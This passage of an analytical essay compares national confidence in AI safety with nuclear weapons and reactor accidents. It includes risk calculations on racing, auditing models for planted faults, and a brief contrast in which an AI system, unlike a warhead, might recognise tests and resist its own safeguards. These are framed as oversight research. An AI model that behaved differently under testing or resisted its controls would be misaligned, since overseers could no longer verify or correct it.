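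An official who can't check the model can still check whether the expert has had a chance to learn how such models behave. Kahneman and Klein recommend judging experts by their environment and experience, and paying little attention to how certain they sound. The official could ask a developer's safety team how often it had predicted a new model's behaviour before testing it, and how often it had been right. A team with a good record would deserve some trust on similar models. If the team had never written down a prediction, the official would have little reason to rely on its confidence, even if its members were highly qualified.

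Asking several developers helps only if they have different evidence. Kahneman and Klein warn that flimsy and repetitive information tends to make people too confident because it fits together so well. Three company heads who say the same thing may be relying on the same kind of test and missing the same problems.

A government can also employ its own experts. Britain's state-backed AI Security Institute researches advanced models and tests some of them before release. In October 2026 it published guidance on gaps in how developers train and test frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*). Its directors can write directly to the head of government, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), so their warnings don't have to pass through a company's managers first.

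State testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and their tests have the same limits as everyone else's. They can also lose control of a test. The British institute, AISI, paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after an incident of its own and had resumed most of its testing by October, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

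Officials have the least reason for confidence when they compare their own country's control of AI with a rival's. If American companies tell an American official that Chinese laboratories are careless, the official is relying on competitors who know little about those laboratories. An official in Beijing has the same problem with what Chinese companies say about OpenAI.

### Why being safer need not justify racing

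Suppose a state has solved all these problems and knows that its laboratories are twice as safe as its rival's. If both work at a careful pace, its system has a 10% chance of escaping control and the rival's has a 20% chance. As in the earlier example, only the first working system matters. The state has a 60% chance of being first if it stays careful and an 80% chance if it hurries.

At the careful pace, the overall risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 20%, or 14%. If hurrying made no difference to the state's own safety, the risk would fall to 12%. But hurrying usually means less testing. Racing reduces the overall risk only if:

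(increase in chance of being first × gap between the two risks) > (new chance of being first × risk added by hurrying)

The left side is 0.2 × 10 percentage points, or 2 points. The right side is 0.8 times the increase in the state's own risk from hurrying, so the benefit is gone once that increase reaches 2.5 points. If the state's own risk rises from 10% to 15%, the overall risk is 16%, and the world would have been safer if the better laboratory had not hurried.

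A larger gap between the two risk estimates leaves more room for haste. If the state put its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 40%, its own risk could rise to almost 14% before racing stopped being worthwhile. Its advantage would have to be real and large, and would have to remain despite the haste. The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't react. If the rival hurried too, it would regain some of the lost ground, and its system would be more dangerous.

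Theft could eliminate the advantage. Christiano thinks security at the leading laboratories is too weak to stop others from stealing a very powerful system or the methods for building it. If he is right, a careful country that hurries may end up building the system for a careless one. One of the outcomes Gibbs fears most is that the United States decides further development is unsafe after an adversary already has the technology. He therefore wants laboratories to stop improving their methods until they can protect them. This argument could convince even a government that believes its own developers are the most careful in the world.

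### Evidence that would justify each belief

To justify absolute confidence, a developer would need to show that it can predict how its systems behave in situations that neither training nor its own tests covered. It could write down its predictions for each new model and let outsiders choose the situations. If the predictions held through several generations, each much more capable than the last, the developer would have the kind of practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein require.

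It would also need to know how often its audits miss something. A separate team could plant faults in models and see whether the auditors find them. If the auditors found all of 30 planted faults, the same formula as before implies that they would probably miss fewer than one in ten faults of that kind. Faults that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones, so passing this test would be a minimum requirement. The resulting confidence would apply only to systems and uses like those in the trials, and a developer would have to re-establish it after any large change.

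To test whether one country is better than the other at controlling AI, American and Chinese auditors could search for planted faults in the same set of models. A neutral group could prepare the models, so neither side would have to reveal its own frontier systems. The contest would compare the two sides' skill at finding faults, but not how carefully they use that skill under pressure. A government that cites its advantage as a reason to race would also need evidence that its laboratories stay safer than its rival's when they are in a hurry.

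An official would need to hear from testers who have full access to the developer's systems, don't depend on it for money, and can report bad news without asking permission. Their assurances would mean more if they had sometimes refused to give them and events had proved them right. Before the tests begin, the official could ask the developer to write down which results would make it stop. If the developer can't name any, a good result shouldn't make the official more confident.

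## How nuclear states judge their own arsenals and their rivals'

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a government trusting itself, but not others, with a dangerous technology. For decades American officials assured the public that their bombs would not go off by accident, while American experts worried about bombs poorer countries might build. Historians can now read many of the American accident reports and check how well founded that confidence was.

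### Gusterson's double standard

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson has spent decades talking with weapons scientists at the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories. In *Orientalism and the Arms Race* (1991), he examined how people in the West speak about poorer countries that want nuclear weapons. His best-known article on the subject, *Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination* (1999), argues that four common objections to such countries having the bomb also applied to the states that already had it.

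| Objection to new nuclear states | How it applied to established ones |
|---|---|
| They are too poor to spend money on bombs | The United States also had poor citizens and spent far more |
| Deterrence would be unstable, because missiles would arrive within minutes | Some Cold War missiles could also have reached their targets within minutes |
| They lack the technical skill to keep the weapons safe | American bombers crashed with hydrogen bombs on board |
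| Their leaders are not mature or accountable enough | An American president can order a nuclear attack alone |

Gusterson calls this way of thinking "nuclear orientalism" and found it among both supporters and critics of the arms race. *A Double Standard on Nuclear Weapons?* (Gusterson, 2006) quotes Kenneth Adelman, an official under President Reagan, who saw the real danger in "some miserable Third World country". It also quotes Hans Bethe, a physicist who worked for disarmament for decades but thought "more responsible countries" needed nuclear weapons to deter the others.

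In a 2017 talk published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, Gusterson discussed the claim that public opinion restrains democracies more than developing countries. He pointed out that Britain, France and the United States all decided to build the bomb without public debate. He also recalled President Nixon telling a group of congressmen that he could pick up a telephone and, 25 minutes later, millions of people would be dead.

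Doubts about another state's reliability can persist even as relations improve. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarises a 2014 study of how Americans and Indians discussed nuclear relations after 2001. It found that the discussion presented both countries as rational and responsible, but also marked India as a non-Western country that might prove irresponsible. The United States still agreed to civil nuclear trade with India during those years, so these doubts did not rule out a deal.

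Gusterson's quotations show that respected people held the double standard, but not how common it was. Most of them also concern whether foreign leaders would start a nuclear war on purpose. That is a judgement about character, much like the claim that one's own side has better values, and it is little help in predicting whose bombs are likelier to explode by accident. An objection can also apply to two states but much more strongly to one of them.

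### Two theories of accidents

The political scientist Scott Sagan studied nuclear weapons accidents in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to Princeton University Press, he challenged the optimism that scholars, policymakers and the public had drawn from an apparently excellent safety record. He used formerly secret American archives to test two competing theories.

High reliability theory holds that a well-designed organisation can prevent serious accidents even with very dangerous technology, if its leaders put safety first, build in backups, train people constantly and learn from mistakes. Purcell (1999), an anaesthetist who reviewed the book for a military medical journal, notes that supporters of the theory cite American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with few disasters.

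Normal accident theory holds that serious accidents are rare but inevitable in some systems, however hard people try to prevent them. Sagan (2001), in *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, names two features that make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, where parts can affect one another in ways nobody predicted. The second is tight coupling, where there is little time to stop a problem once it starts, as with missiles on alert.

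The theories disagree most clearly about backups. A second safety check helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. But backups make a system more complex, and people may be less careful when they know someone else is checking. In August 2007 an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that its pilots thought carried conventional warheads. Sagan explains in *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar, that nobody had double-checked because everyone assumed someone else would.

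The American arsenal was a hard test for the pessimistic theory. It had ample money, strict military discipline and leaders who badly wanted to avoid an accident. Sagan nevertheless found a series of close calls, several of them during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962:

- A guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing a fence. At an airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm went off, and pilots ran to their aircraft believing that war had begun. An official drove onto the runway to stop them. The intruder was a bear.
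- At Vandenberg in California, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles and aimed them at the Soviet bloc and China. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific, because a test was on the schedule. Nobody had considered how this might look to Moscow.
- A technician put a training tape into a working radar system, and confused operators reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida.

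Charles Perrow praised the book warmly, as one would expect from the developer of normal accident theory. A supporter of the rival theory could reply that the checks worked, since none of these errors led to war. That fairly describes some of the errors, but in Wisconsin the last check was a man in a car whose presence nobody had planned.

### Goldsboro and Thule

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs, each more than 200 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. One came down by parachute and went through most of the steps it would have in a real attack. Officials told the public there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion.

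Parker Jones, who supervised weapons safety at Sandia National Laboratories, took a different view in a 1969 memorandum. He concluded that three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms had given no protection and that one simple low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He also thought it credible that a short circuit could have bypassed the switch as the aircraft broke up. The physicist Ralph Lapp had published a rougher account of the failed safety mechanisms in 1962, but Jones's analysis stayed secret until 2013, 52 years after the accident, when the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained a copy.

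The second accident was impossible to hide. On January 21, 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near the American base at Thule in Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, officially banned nuclear weapons from its territory. The Danish public learned only in 1995 that a prime minister had privately let the Americans know in 1957 that he would not object to such weapons at Thule.

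Sagan's archives also show that the Air Force kept the bomber over Thule as a backup for the base's radar station, which watched for Soviet missiles. If the radar went silent, the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. But if the bomber had crashed on the base and a bomb had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft at the moment of a nuclear explosion, which would have looked like a Soviet attack.

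Official confidence survived accidents like these. In September 1980 a repairman near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which pierced the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. Hours later the missile blew up and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate, but one airman died. The secretary of the Air Force said he believed the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate" and that "accidents happen". The Air Force blamed the dead man for turning on a fan without orders, but the colleague who had been with him disputed this.

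The people who knew the weapons best were less confident. In his review, Sagan credits engineers at Sandia, including Bob Peurifoy and Stan Spray, with designing better safety devices and fighting to get them into the arsenal. Senior Air Force officers and civilians often resisted because they feared the devices would make the weapons less ready for use. Much of the later improvement in safety therefore came from people who doubted the existing weapons were safe enough.

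A paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024) gives the designers more credit for the overall record, attributing the absence of accidental detonations to simple mechanical parts and three design principles. Isolation keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the bomb. Incompatibility makes the arming signal a pattern that no fire or lightning strike is likely to produce. Inoperability makes a vital part fail early in an accident, before the other protections give way. These are good principles, but the first American bomb with the full set of modern devices entered service only in 1977, after the accidents at Goldsboro and Thule.

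The clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The Pentagon's official list has 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the same reasoning as with clean trials of an AI system, that record can't rule out a 9% chance of a nuclear explosion in each accident. Some of the early bombs had no nuclear core inside when they fell, so they could not have caused a nuclear explosion. If only half of the accidents count, the record can't rule out a chance of about 17%. Engineers had better evidence from component tests, but an official who cited only the record was overstating the evidence for safety.

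### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Sagan predicted that they would have accidents for the same organisational reasons as the superpowers, and by 2001 he had examples from both countries.

Just before Pakistan's nuclear tests, intelligence officers warned its prime minister that Indian and Israeli aircraft were about to attack the test site. No attack came. The officers may have misidentified an aircraft or invented the threat to push him into testing. In January 2001, India's defence secretary visited a missile factory in Hyderabad, where the manager accidentally touched the start button of a missile on display. The missile flew through the body of the official in charge of quality control and killed him.

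On March 9, 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The missile, which carried no warhead, flew more than 100 kilometres through Pakistani airspace and came down near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. Pakistan announced the incident the next day, and India said on March 11 that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had caused the launch.

India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, told parliament that the missile system was very reliable and safe and that India's safety procedures were of the highest order. He also promised a review of those procedures. Pakistan's foreign ministry said the accident revealed serious weaknesses in how India handled strategic weapons, and asked whether the armed forces or some rogue group had been in charge of the missile. When President Biden questioned the security of Pakistan's own arsenal that October, its foreign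 minister replied that Pakistan met international standards and that such questions should go to India.

Pakistan demanded a joint inquiry. India refused and conducted its own inquiry, which found that officers had departed from standard procedures. In August, India dismissed three of them. Pakistan called the outcome inadequate and repeated its demand.

India had good reasons to refuse a joint inquiry, however safe it thought its own system was. The inquiry would have shown its main enemy how an Indian missile unit works, and Pakistan had an interest in making India look careless. But the refusal left India's armed forces to judge themselves. They blamed a few people who had broken the rules, which allowed the government to go on calling the system safe without asking whether the rules were good enough. The U.S. Air Force had done much the same after Damascus.

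Since 2007 the two governments have had an agreement to tell each other at once about any accident involving nuclear weapons that could spread radiation across the border or start a war. By making it, each accepted that an accident could happen on its own side. The agreement didn't cover a conventional missile that went astray.

### Whether some arsenals really were safer

The best reply to Gusterson is that arsenals do differ in safety. After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found the bomb design in Iraq's plans so unstable that one of them said he would not want to be nearby if the bomb fell off a desk. American designers required that an accident setting off the explosives at any one point have almost no chance of causing a nuclear explosion. An American who considered the Iraqi design more dangerous was right, for technical reasons unrelated to national pride.

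But these differences didn't divide Western countries neatly from the rest. Until 1998, the Royal Air Force armed some of its nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's, without a code. When the government's scientific adviser proposed stronger controls, the Royal Navy objected because it trusted its senior officers, saying it would be invidious to suggest that they might disobey orders.

One state's arsenal can also be safer than another's in some respects and more dangerous in others. Sagan notes that India, and most likely Pakistan, did not normally keep warheads mounted on missiles or aircraft in peacetime. This reduced the risk of an accident like the 1961 crash in North Carolina of an American bomber carrying nuclear weapons. But the two countries share a border, so either government would have only minutes to decide how to respond to a false warning. Whether the American or the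 South Asian arsenals seem safer would depend on whether one worried more about bomber crashes or false alarms.

Americans have also misjudged China. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, describes decades of contact with Chinese weapons scientists and rejects the common American belief that China's weapons programme succeeded mainly through imitation and theft. He thinks this belief underestimates China's ability to innovate. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in an interview with Schmidt Sciences, calls China's safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power "remarkable". Civilian records are only indirect evidence about warhead safety, but they don't support the idea that Chinese engineers are generally careless with dangerous technology.

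Sagan avoids Gusterson's criticism by applying the same theory to every country. He looked for faults in the American arsenal before turning to India and Pakistan, and he asks the same questions in each case, such as how complex the system is and how quickly events can run out of control. He still concludes that the dangers in South Asia are serious. Comparing arsenals this way, unlike relying on general impressions of how mature or responsible a country is, can justify a belief that one arsenal is safer than another.

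### When the United States helped its rivals

The United States has at times shared nuclear safety technology with its rivals, which suggests that confidence in one's own safeguards does not necessarily prevent cooperation. *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, a 2024 study by Ding, examines when it did so. One of his main examples is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

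Coded locks on nuclear weapons came from American doubts about America's own weapons. In 1960 Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist, toured NATO bases in Europe with members of Congress. At one base, a single young American soldier was guarding nuclear bombs mounted on German aircraft. Agnew helped promote the idea of a coded lock, and in 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for the American weapons in Europe.

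Ding compares American dealings with four countries:

- The Soviet Union, in the early 1960s. American officials decided that they would be safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. In December 1962 a Pentagon official described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear of it.
- Russia, in the 1990s. Scientists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together closely, especially on protecting nuclear material from theft.
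- China, in the 1990s. Chinese weapons scientists were interested in the locks, but Washington would not share them.
- Pakistan, after 2001. The United States paid for equipment and training to guard the arsenal but withheld its lock technology. Pakistani officials, for their part, feared that American devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

All four cases offered a shared benefit, so the benefit alone can't explain why the results differed. Ding attributes the difference to the technology and to trust between the engineers who would have to transfer it. The early locks were simple enough that a rival's engineers could use the idea alone. Later locks were built so deeply into the warhead that explaining them usefully might have revealed how the warhead worked. Engineers also have to work together to pass on the know-how that complex technology requires, which is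 hard unless they already trust one another.

Hecker's history shows how slowly such trust develops. The American physicist Ray Nix and the Chinese physicist Yang Fujia met as young researchers in Copenhagen in 1964 and stayed in touch. In 1978 Agnew, then the laboratory's director, hosted Yang and a Chinese delegation at Los Alamos. Yang later invited Agnew to China's nuclear test site, and Agnew became the first Westerner to visit it. He talked with the staff, watched them drill and took home rock samples. Hecker credits later cooperation with helping China build a modern nuclear regulator and better protect its nuclear materials.

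Four cases is a small sample, and other explanations fit some of them. China made its request in the 1990s, a decade that began just after the killings around Tiananmen Square and ended with American accusations of nuclear espionage, so Washington might have refused to share even a simple device. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) agrees with Ding that earlier contact between experts can be critical. That contact is now weak. NTI (2026), a nuclear security nonprofit, helped host a meeting of American and Chinese experts near Beijing in July 2026 and reported that rivalry had derailed the official talks.

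The United States refused help mainly because of secrecy, law and distrust, and in none of the four cases because it trusted its own weapons. If anything, its confidence gave it a reason to help, since it thought its locks were better than the other side's. This is why *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) can cite Cold War nuclear safety as a precedent for talks between rivals about AI.

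However, Washington gave up very little by sharing the idea of a lock. It did not have to build fewer bombs, fly fewer bombers or let Soviet inspectors look at its own safeguards. In a 1971 agreement, each superpower promised to warn the other of nuclear accidents and to improve its own safeguards, but only "as it deems necessary". A government fully confident in its own controls can accept both kinds of cooperation. The objection concerns limits on what a state does at home, which Ding's cases don't test.

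### Where the parallel with AI fails

A warhead does not act by itself, and it can explode by accident only if something happens to it, such as a fall, a fire or a mistake by its crew. It also can't recognise a test and behave differently, so engineers can drop a dummy bomb from a crane and trust that a real one would respond in the same way. A lock on a warhead only has to resist people, whereas a lock on a capable AI system may have to resist the system itself. A warhead can also provide deterrence while sitting in a bunker for thirty years, but an AI agent is useful only when it is doing something, often with access to other computers.

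Engineers also understood the physics well enough to list what might set off a bomb and design an arming signal that none of those things would produce. Nobody can yet make such a list for a frontier model. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* calls AI an "unassurable" technology, meaning that engineers can't establish its safety to the standard that nuclear control systems require, and recommends keeping it out of them. American officials were overconfident about their bombs even though the designers knew how the bombs worked, and officials who are equally confident about AI have less reason to be.

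Finally, states owned the weapons. Kennedy could order locks, and the armed forces had to install them, though they did not always follow the order's intent. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, which the Air Force denies. Governments also held the accident reports, so those who hid the Goldsboro accident knew what had happened. With AI, private companies hold most of the evidence, and a minister may be confident only because nobody has passed that evidence on. But companies can't keep secrets as well as governments can, and outsiders can test many of their products. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' July 2026 break-ins within the same month, whereas Jones's memorandum on Goldsboro stayed secret for 44 years.

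## Whether accidents at home have corrected national confidence

One hope for AI is that an accident at home would convince a government of a danger that it ignores when a rival warns of it. Officials can dismiss a foreign warning as propaganda more easily than a wrecked reactor in their own country. No American bomb ever set off a nuclear explosion by accident, so officials could go on calling the arsenal safe. Reactors have failed much more visibly, and the hope can be tested against reactor accidents in the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan, as well as a leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory.

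### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and partly melted. The reactor building contained nearly all the radioactive material, and the accident injured nobody. President Carter asked a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate.

American reactors had run for years without any evidence that they had hurt a member of the public. The Kemeny Commission's *Attitudes and Practices* describes how the belief that they were safe enough "grew into a conviction". Regulators had concentrated on equipment and assumed that control-room operators could only improve matters. One senior regulator used the word "mindset" five times in ten minutes of testimony.

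The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission* looked beyond the operators at Three Mile Island, who had misread their instruments, and called for fundamental changes in organisation, procedures and "above all" in the attitudes of the regulator and probably the whole industry. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects incident reports from American plants and shares them with the others. Resources for the Future's *A Bad Year for Nuclear Power* judged that American complacency had ended, but it did not end for good. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a campaign in Congress in the 1990s against the stricter regulation.

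Rivals did not cooperate much more as a result. Sigvard Eklund, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), recommended two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents promptly and one on helping the country affected. According to Fischer's history of the agency, its governing board thought guidelines would be enough. Several Western governments stressed that safety was each nation's own responsibility. The IAEA did extend an incident-reporting system to all interested members in 1983. The idea had met years of resistance, since a list of incidents could embarrass a plant's builders or operators.

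### How Moscow read the American accident

Anatoly Aleksandrov, president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, was a leading supporter of the RBMK, the reactor type used at Chernobyl. The Sakharov Foundation's *The Myths of Yablokov* reports that the newspaper Izvestia quoted him as saying that such an accident "can only happen in a capitalist country where they put profits ahead of safety". A Harvard physicist who was lecturing in the Soviet Union that week told audiences that no engineer should believe this. The physicist predicted a really bad Soviet accident within ten years, though he published this recollection after Chernobyl had proved him right.

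Aleksandrov's remark expresses comparative confidence more plainly than anything American or Chinese leaders have said publicly about AI. He didn't deny that reactors could fail, but he blamed the failure on the rival's political system, so he saw no reason to worry about his own country's reactors.

It is less clear how far Soviet engineers shared this view. The IAEA reported in 1986 that the RBMK's designers had made improvements after studying accidents such as Three Mile Island, but in 1992 its director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons. The later judgement deserves more weight, because the 1986 report relied heavily on what Soviet experts had told the agency.

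### What Soviet officials believed before Chernobyl

In an interview reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Peace and Plenty in Pripyat*, a Soviet official put the odds of a meltdown at "one in 10,000 years". By 1986, RBMK reactors had run for a combined total of little more than 100 years. By the rule of thumb used earlier for AI tests, even a disaster-free record of that length can't rule out a disaster rate of 3% a year, 300 times the official's figure.

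There had also been earlier accidents, at an RBMK reactor near Leningrad in 1975 and at Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982. The staff at Chernobyl never learned what had caused the Leningrad accident. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found that the rods meant to shut the reactor down could briefly increase its power. The chief designer told the other plants and promised to correct the fault, but did not. Apparently many people in the industry thought the conditions in which the fault mattered would never arise.

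Some Soviet officials were worried. In a passage that somebody underlined, a KGB officer in Moscow wrote in May 1983 that the Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl plants were the most dangerous in the country, because their design made it practically impossible to add a protective shell (Samoylov, 1983).

### The explosion and the first explanation

On the night of April 26, 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the pumps until emergency generators started. Two features of the design made the test dangerous:

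- When cooling water in the core turned to steam, the nuclear reaction could speed up. The extra heat then boiled more water.
- A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most control rods. When a rod dropped from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly increased the reaction there.

The crew at Chernobyl had pulled out nearly all the control rods. When they pressed the emergency button, the rods started to move back in, and within seconds the reactor exploded. Nobody knows for certain what began the power surge, but the rods probably contributed decisively.

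The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed the accident in secret on July 3. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, mainly blamed the crew but also described the faults in the rods and the cooling. He expected foreign inspectors to reject the reactor, and proposed building no more after six unfinished ones were completed. According to the notes of the Politburo (1986) session, he said that "mistaken confidence in the absolute safety" of the plant had become "a dangerous conviction", almost the same words Kemeny's commission had used about the Americans.

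Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, asked the Chernobyl plant's director why he had been so complacent after 104 failures in five years. The director replied that the failures had given no hint of anything like this. A deputy minister from the ministry responsible for the reactor still insisted that it was safe if people followed the rules, and Gorbachev accused him of defending professional pride. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) also records Gorbachev complaining that scientists and ministers had always told the leadership that everything was under control.

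Gorbachev reminded the meeting that the Americans had started no new nuclear plants since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. No Soviet leader had treated that accident as an example to learn from until after Chernobyl.

The public heard a simpler story. *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* (1986), a report on the Politburo's statement in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, put the crew's misconduct in its headline. In August a Soviet delegation told more than 500 experts in Vienna that the crew had broken an improbable series of rules. The delegation explained how steam could speed up the reaction but left out the fault in the rods. The IAEA's safety advisory group, INSAG, found the account plausible and largely repeated it in INSAG-1, the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986).

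### The revision of 1992

The Soviet nuclear regulator later opened a new investigation under Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl. In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, Steinberg recalls that the institutes behind the reactor refused to hand over their data. His team found what it needed in the evidence from the criminal investigation, radioactive papers that the Supreme Court kept in a separate room. He also says that one of those institutes, which went on to prepare the report for Vienna, had examined 13 possible causes by June 1986 and confirmed only the one involving the rods.

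INSAG revised its view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, published by the IAEA in 1992), putting much more of the blame on the reactor's design. Some of the crew's supposed offences had broken no rule. The delegation in Vienna had said, for instance, that regulations forbade running the reactor for long at very low power, but no such regulation existed at the time. INSAG still severely criticised the crew for changing the test as they went along. It traced the accident to a poor "safety culture" among Soviet designers, operators and regulators.

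Steinberg's commission cited psychological research which found that Chernobyl's staff were no better and no worse than those at other Soviet plants. This matters for confidence because, if an ordinary crew could destroy the reactor, every RBMK was dangerous, and dismissing the crew at Chernobyl would not have fixed that.

Soviet engineers began modifying the other RBMKs in the summer of 1986, before the public explanation changed. They eventually replaced the rods and cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. Soviet leaders had therefore lost much of their confidence in the reactor while their delegation was still defending its reputation in Vienna. A foreign government would have learned more about the leaders' beliefs from the repairs than from the delegation's speeches.

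### What the rivals agreed to

After Three Mile Island, the IAEA's board rejected Eklund's two proposed treaties, but it moved quickly after Chernobyl. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the board decided on May 21 to have experts draft both treaties. States adopted them at a special session that ended on September 26.

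Under the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a country must report an accident that could spread significant radiation across a border. Chernobyl had just shown the need for this, since the world did not learn of the accident for two days. Gorbachev himself asked the Politburo why the first news of the radioactive cloud had come from Sweden. The treaty came into force in October 1986 and now has 136 parties, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) covers help for the affected country.

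In May 1989 nuclear plant operators from East and West met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Its members exchange incident reports, much as American plants do through INPO, and they later began sending engineers to review one another's plants. Letting a former enemy's engineers into a control room takes more trust than promising to telephone after an accident. But operators join voluntarily, and the association can't order a plant to close.

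Neither the treaties nor the association limited what reactors a country could build. The IAEA's detailed safety codes remained recommendations, and the drafters of another safety convention in the 1990s left them out. The most costly restriction to result from Chernobyl was Moscow's own decision to give up new RBMK plants.

### "It could not happen here"

After Chernobyl, Western governments and companies reacted much as Aleksandrov had in 1979. The interviewer's introduction to *Innovation and Conservatism in the New Soviet Leadership* (Medvedev 1986) noted the implication that "everything is entirely different over there". Western spokesmen stressed how their own reactors differed from the RBMK and repeated the Soviet account, which blamed human error. That account suited both sides, because it protected the Soviet designers and let Westerners add that their own operators were better trained.

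The Western claim had a sound technical basis. American power companies did not use reactors like the RBMK, and the building at Three Mile Island had contained a partial meltdown. This particular accident probably could not have happened at an ordinary American plant, but that did not rule out a disaster of another kind at a Western reactor. In *It Can Happen Here*, published in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, Oconnor argued that Americans should stop pretending to handle nuclear energy better than the Soviet Union. The argument went too far about the reactors, but it was a useful reminder that American officials had also been slow to inform the public in 1979.

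An accident abroad can make a country more confident, because it can nearly always blame the accident on some difference between the two countries.

### Fukushima

Japan is the clearest case of a country that learned too little from foreign accidents. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member inquiry, which held 900 hours of hearings and reported in 2012. Banks, in *The Fukushima accident*, quotes its finding that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". The inquiry accused the government, the regulators and the operator of collusion. Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the inquiry called this "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise.

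In a foreword to the English version, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, linked the accident to national pride. He wrote that at a time of soaring self-confidence, a small elite had lost interest in anything not invented in Japan. He thought this attitude helped explain how the industry avoided absorbing the lessons of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

Kurokawa also called the disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as obedience and reluctance to question authority. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* remarks that this put the responsibility on Japanese culture rather than on any organisation. Ikeda's (2012) *Was the Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident "Made in Japan"?* questioned the explanation. It is a poor one for other countries to learn from, since a French official who believes that Japanese obedience caused the disaster can conclude that France is safe.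 Collusion is a more useful diagnosis, because any country can check whether its own regulator is too close to the industry.

Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and replaced its nuclear regulator. Switzerland proposed making stricter reactor safety requirements internationally binding, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration without legal force.

### Sverdlovsk

Five days after the accident at Three Mile Island, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. The Soviet Union had joined a treaty banning biological weapons, so admitting the leak would have meant admitting that it was breaking the treaty.

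The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, and Moscow rejected them. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to America to present the meat story, which some Western scientists found plausible. President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge that the military was responsible until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Two years later the American biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

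The people who ran the laboratory may well have become more careful. But the Soviet weapons programme kept growing through the 1980s, and no safety agreement with rivals followed. Laboratories elsewhere couldn't learn from the accident because the official account denied that a laboratory was involved.

### When accidents changed minds

| Accident | Could the government hide it? | Did investigators blame the system? | Did leaders have reason to admit the cause? | Did official confidence fall? |
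|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leningrad, 1975 | Mostly | No | No | Little sign of it |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | No | Yes, within months | Yes | Yes |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | For 13 years | No | No | Little sign of it |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | No | Partly in 1986, fully by 1992 | Partly | Yes, first in private |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

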